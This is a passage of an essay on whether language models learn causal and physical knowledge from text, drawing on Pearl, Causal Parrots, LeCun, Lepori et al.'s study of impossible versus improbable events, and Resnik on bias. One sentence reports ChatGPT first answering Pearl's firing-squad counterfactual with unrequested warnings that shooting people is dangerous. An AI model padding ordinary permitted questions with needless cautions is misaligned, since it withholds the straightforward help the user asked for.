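If *X* controls *Y*, forcing *X* on makes *Y* come on 90% of the time. If *Y* controls *X*, forcing *X* on has no effect on *Y*, which is still on half the time. A million more observations would only confirm the first table. A model trained to predict *Y* from *X* could reach the same minimum loss, about 0.33, with all three kinds of wiring, so better prediction would not help distinguish them.

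Pearl's "ladder of causation" has three levels: observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened otherwise. Data from one level are not in general enough to answer questions about a higher one. This limit applies to "statistical" in the association sense, and it is a mathematical fact that no amount of data or computing power removes. An analyst can get past it only with experiments or with assumptions about the causes.

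### Text that reports experiments

A language model is trained on what people write about the lamps, including reports of experiments, rather than on observations of the lamps themselves. Suppose a manual records that an electrician forced *X* on 20 times and *Y* came on in 18 of them. That result is about 1,600 times as probable if *X* controls *Y* as under either of the other arrangements. One sentence can therefore settle which arrangement is correct, even when a million observations of the lamps cannot. The model still learns only associations among tokens, but these differ from associations between the lamps.

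Pearl accepted this in a September 2023 interview for the magazine of the American Statistical Association (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. He said the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore" because text may contain information from the higher levels.

Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a problem from his own book. In it, a captain signals, two soldiers fire, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT initially digressed, with warnings such as that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it explained that the second soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner. Pearl graded that answer A+.

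Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He expected it to need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. Anyone can test this prediction, but he described no test of it in the interview. He also told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches level "one and three-fourths", because a chess program that learns from its own moves can infer nothing about a move it has not tried. That is true of a table of moves and results, but a network uses the same parameters for every position, so what it learns from one move can change its estimate of another.

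In another interview, summarised in *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, Pearl called the output of language models a "salad of rumors". He granted that they can learn from the causal models in human writing, but said this differs from inferring causes from data. *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind*, an online forum post, replies that text also records what people knew, what they decided to do and what happened next. A model that imitates such records might learn ways of reasoning about causes as well as facts about them.

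Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) give the more critical reading in *Causal Parrots*. A scientist can infer from measurements on mountains that temperature falls as altitude rises, while a language model can learn it from Wikipedia. They describe such text as a loophole in the theorem that observations cannot determine causes, because the observed data already contain statements of the causal facts. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. On this view, the model repeats causal knowledge without understanding it and will repeat false claims just as readily.

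They concede that most of this conjecture is practically impossible to check, so they tested how well models answer causal questions. In one set, they gave the models chains of causes, such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% of these right and GPT-4 got all of them right, but the questions were already online, so GPT-4 might have been trained on them.

A smaller set of questions is more revealing because six of them used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", so no text could have stated the causal facts. GPT-3 answered none of the six correctly and GPT-4 answered all six. Six questions are very few, but GPT-4 can't have answered them by reciting stored facts. It must have used something more general, such as the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. It didn't need to understand causation to do this, because the same rule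 works for "is taller than".

The conjecture is most plausible for isolated facts, such as the effect of altitude on temperature. People also learn most of the causal facts they know by reading. Hardly anyone has done the experiments that link smoking to cancer. Pearl likewise compares language models to pupils whose teachers learned from books, but he thinks people differ because they are born with a template for causal models.

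### Learning from sight and action

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. Infants learn that unsupported objects fall long before they can read, and few writers bother to say so. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared how much data a child and a language model receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second:

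16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes.

A language model trained on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of two bytes each receives 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, less than a fiftieth of the data that Yann LeCun estimates a four-year-old has received through sight. LeCun proposes systems that learn from video by predicting an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel, and that also predict the results of their own actions.

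The calculation compares amounts of data, not useful information. Two successive moments of sight are nearly identical, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of experiments. People who are blind from birth also learn how objects behave without visual data. LeCun's argument is stronger for skills such as judging how hard to grip a cup, which people can perform but barely describe.

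Video doesn't remove Pearl's difficulty either. A film of the two lamps might show which one comes on first, but a hidden timer could be switching on both in that order. A system that could operate the lamps itself would find out whether one turns on the other, so acting is the part of LeCun's proposal that helps most with learning causes.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

If text taught nothing about the physical world, a model could not tell unusual events from impossible ones. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is This Just Fantasy?* with sentences about cooling a drink. Cooling it with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Cooling it with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense in any world.

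The probability a model gives a sentence is a poor guide to whether the sentence is impossible or only unlikely. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that under some conditions every model they tested did worse than chance at this distinction. The models gave higher probability to impossible sentences, such as one in which a brake gives a car a parking ticket, than to sentences that were only unlikely. Brakes are closely associated with cars, which raised the probability of the impossible sentence.

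Lepori and colleagues looked inside the models instead. For each pair of sentences, such as the ones with snow and fire, they took the model's vector at the final full stop of each sentence and subtracted one vector from the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives a direction that separates the two categories. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's vector lay further along that direction. Their training sentences were about equally common in all four categories, so frequency alone was unlikely to reveal the answer.

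They tested 11 models, and the method worked much better in those with at least two billion parameters. In these larger models, it matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories, even when the two sentences contained the same words, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a press release about the study, reports roughly 85% accuracy in telling improbable events from impossible ones, where guessing would give 50%. This distinction was the last to emerge during training, and young children also find it hard.

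The vectors also reflected people's doubts. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to people's answers and used it to estimate how many people would call a new event possible. These examples come from the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

| "Someone is about to ..." | People who called it possible | Estimate from internal vectors | Estimate from sentence probability |
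|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Michael Lepori told Brown University that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The study supports the slightly weaker claim that models represent which events people consider possible. A model could have learned this without representing why fire does not cool a drink. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing different violations of physics separately to find out which constraints a model has learned. They report only preliminary evidence that changing the vectors changes what a model writes.

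Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that text teaches only which words go together. But it does not refute Bender and Koller, who could say that a model might sort sentences about fire correctly without connecting "fire" to anything that burns.

### What a nurse is and what a nurse wears

Philip Resnik argues that training on text mixes up kinds of truth that people keep apart. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives three statements, all of them statistically true in the United States today:

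- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Nurses tend to dress in blue on the job.
- Nurses tend to choose a dress for formal events.

Resnik says that language models have no basis for distinguishing three kinds of association with a word such as "nurse". Being a healthcare worker is part of what the word means. Wearing blue clothing is merely common among nurses, and it is acceptable to use it to guess who is a nurse. Wearing a dress is also merely common among them, but it would be objectionable to assume that a woman at a party is a nurse because she is wearing one. "Hospital" and "she" could each appear in 80% of sentences about nurses, although the first reflects the word's meaning and the second reflects who currently does the job.

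Resnik's claim that models have no basis for distinguishing what is true in principle from what is merely common is too strong. The reply to Pearl applies here too, because text contains dictionaries, articles about male nurses and arguments about stereotypes, and so records this distinction as well as the frequencies. GPT-4 could already make the distinction when Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan tested it.

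Readers of *Stochastic parrots extended*, a post on the blog Language Log, objected to the dress example. One of them, Philip Taylor, quoted British figures showing that 91% of nurses and midwives are women and that male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one. At a party of 90 nurses and 90 surgeons, about 82 nurses and 10 surgeons would be women, so a woman chosen at random would have a probability of about 0.89 of being a nurse. Taylor asked how it could be wrong to believe something that the statistics support.

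Resnik agreed in the comments that this was a subtler point than concluding that a particular woman is a nurse. He answered that even if members of some group defaulted on loans more often, a bank should not refuse an applicant for that reason alone, because it would be ignoring everything else about them. He thereby concedes that the probability can be accurate. Whether it is fair to rely on that probability is a moral question. Counts of nurses or defaults cannot settle it, though a model can read what people have written about it.

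Resnik also draws a conclusion about prejudice from the octopus debate. He thinks language models do generalise and probably capture some of the mental structure behind human writing. If they do, there is no reason to expect them to capture grammar and everyday physics but not prejudice. Anyone who believes that a model can learn from text what the writers meant should expect it to learn the writers' stereotypes too.

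He accepts that a model can explain why a stereotype is wrong and can answer without bias when asked directly. But he cites research by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models trained to be less biased described African Americans in positive terms yet still showed prejudice against speakers of African American dialect.
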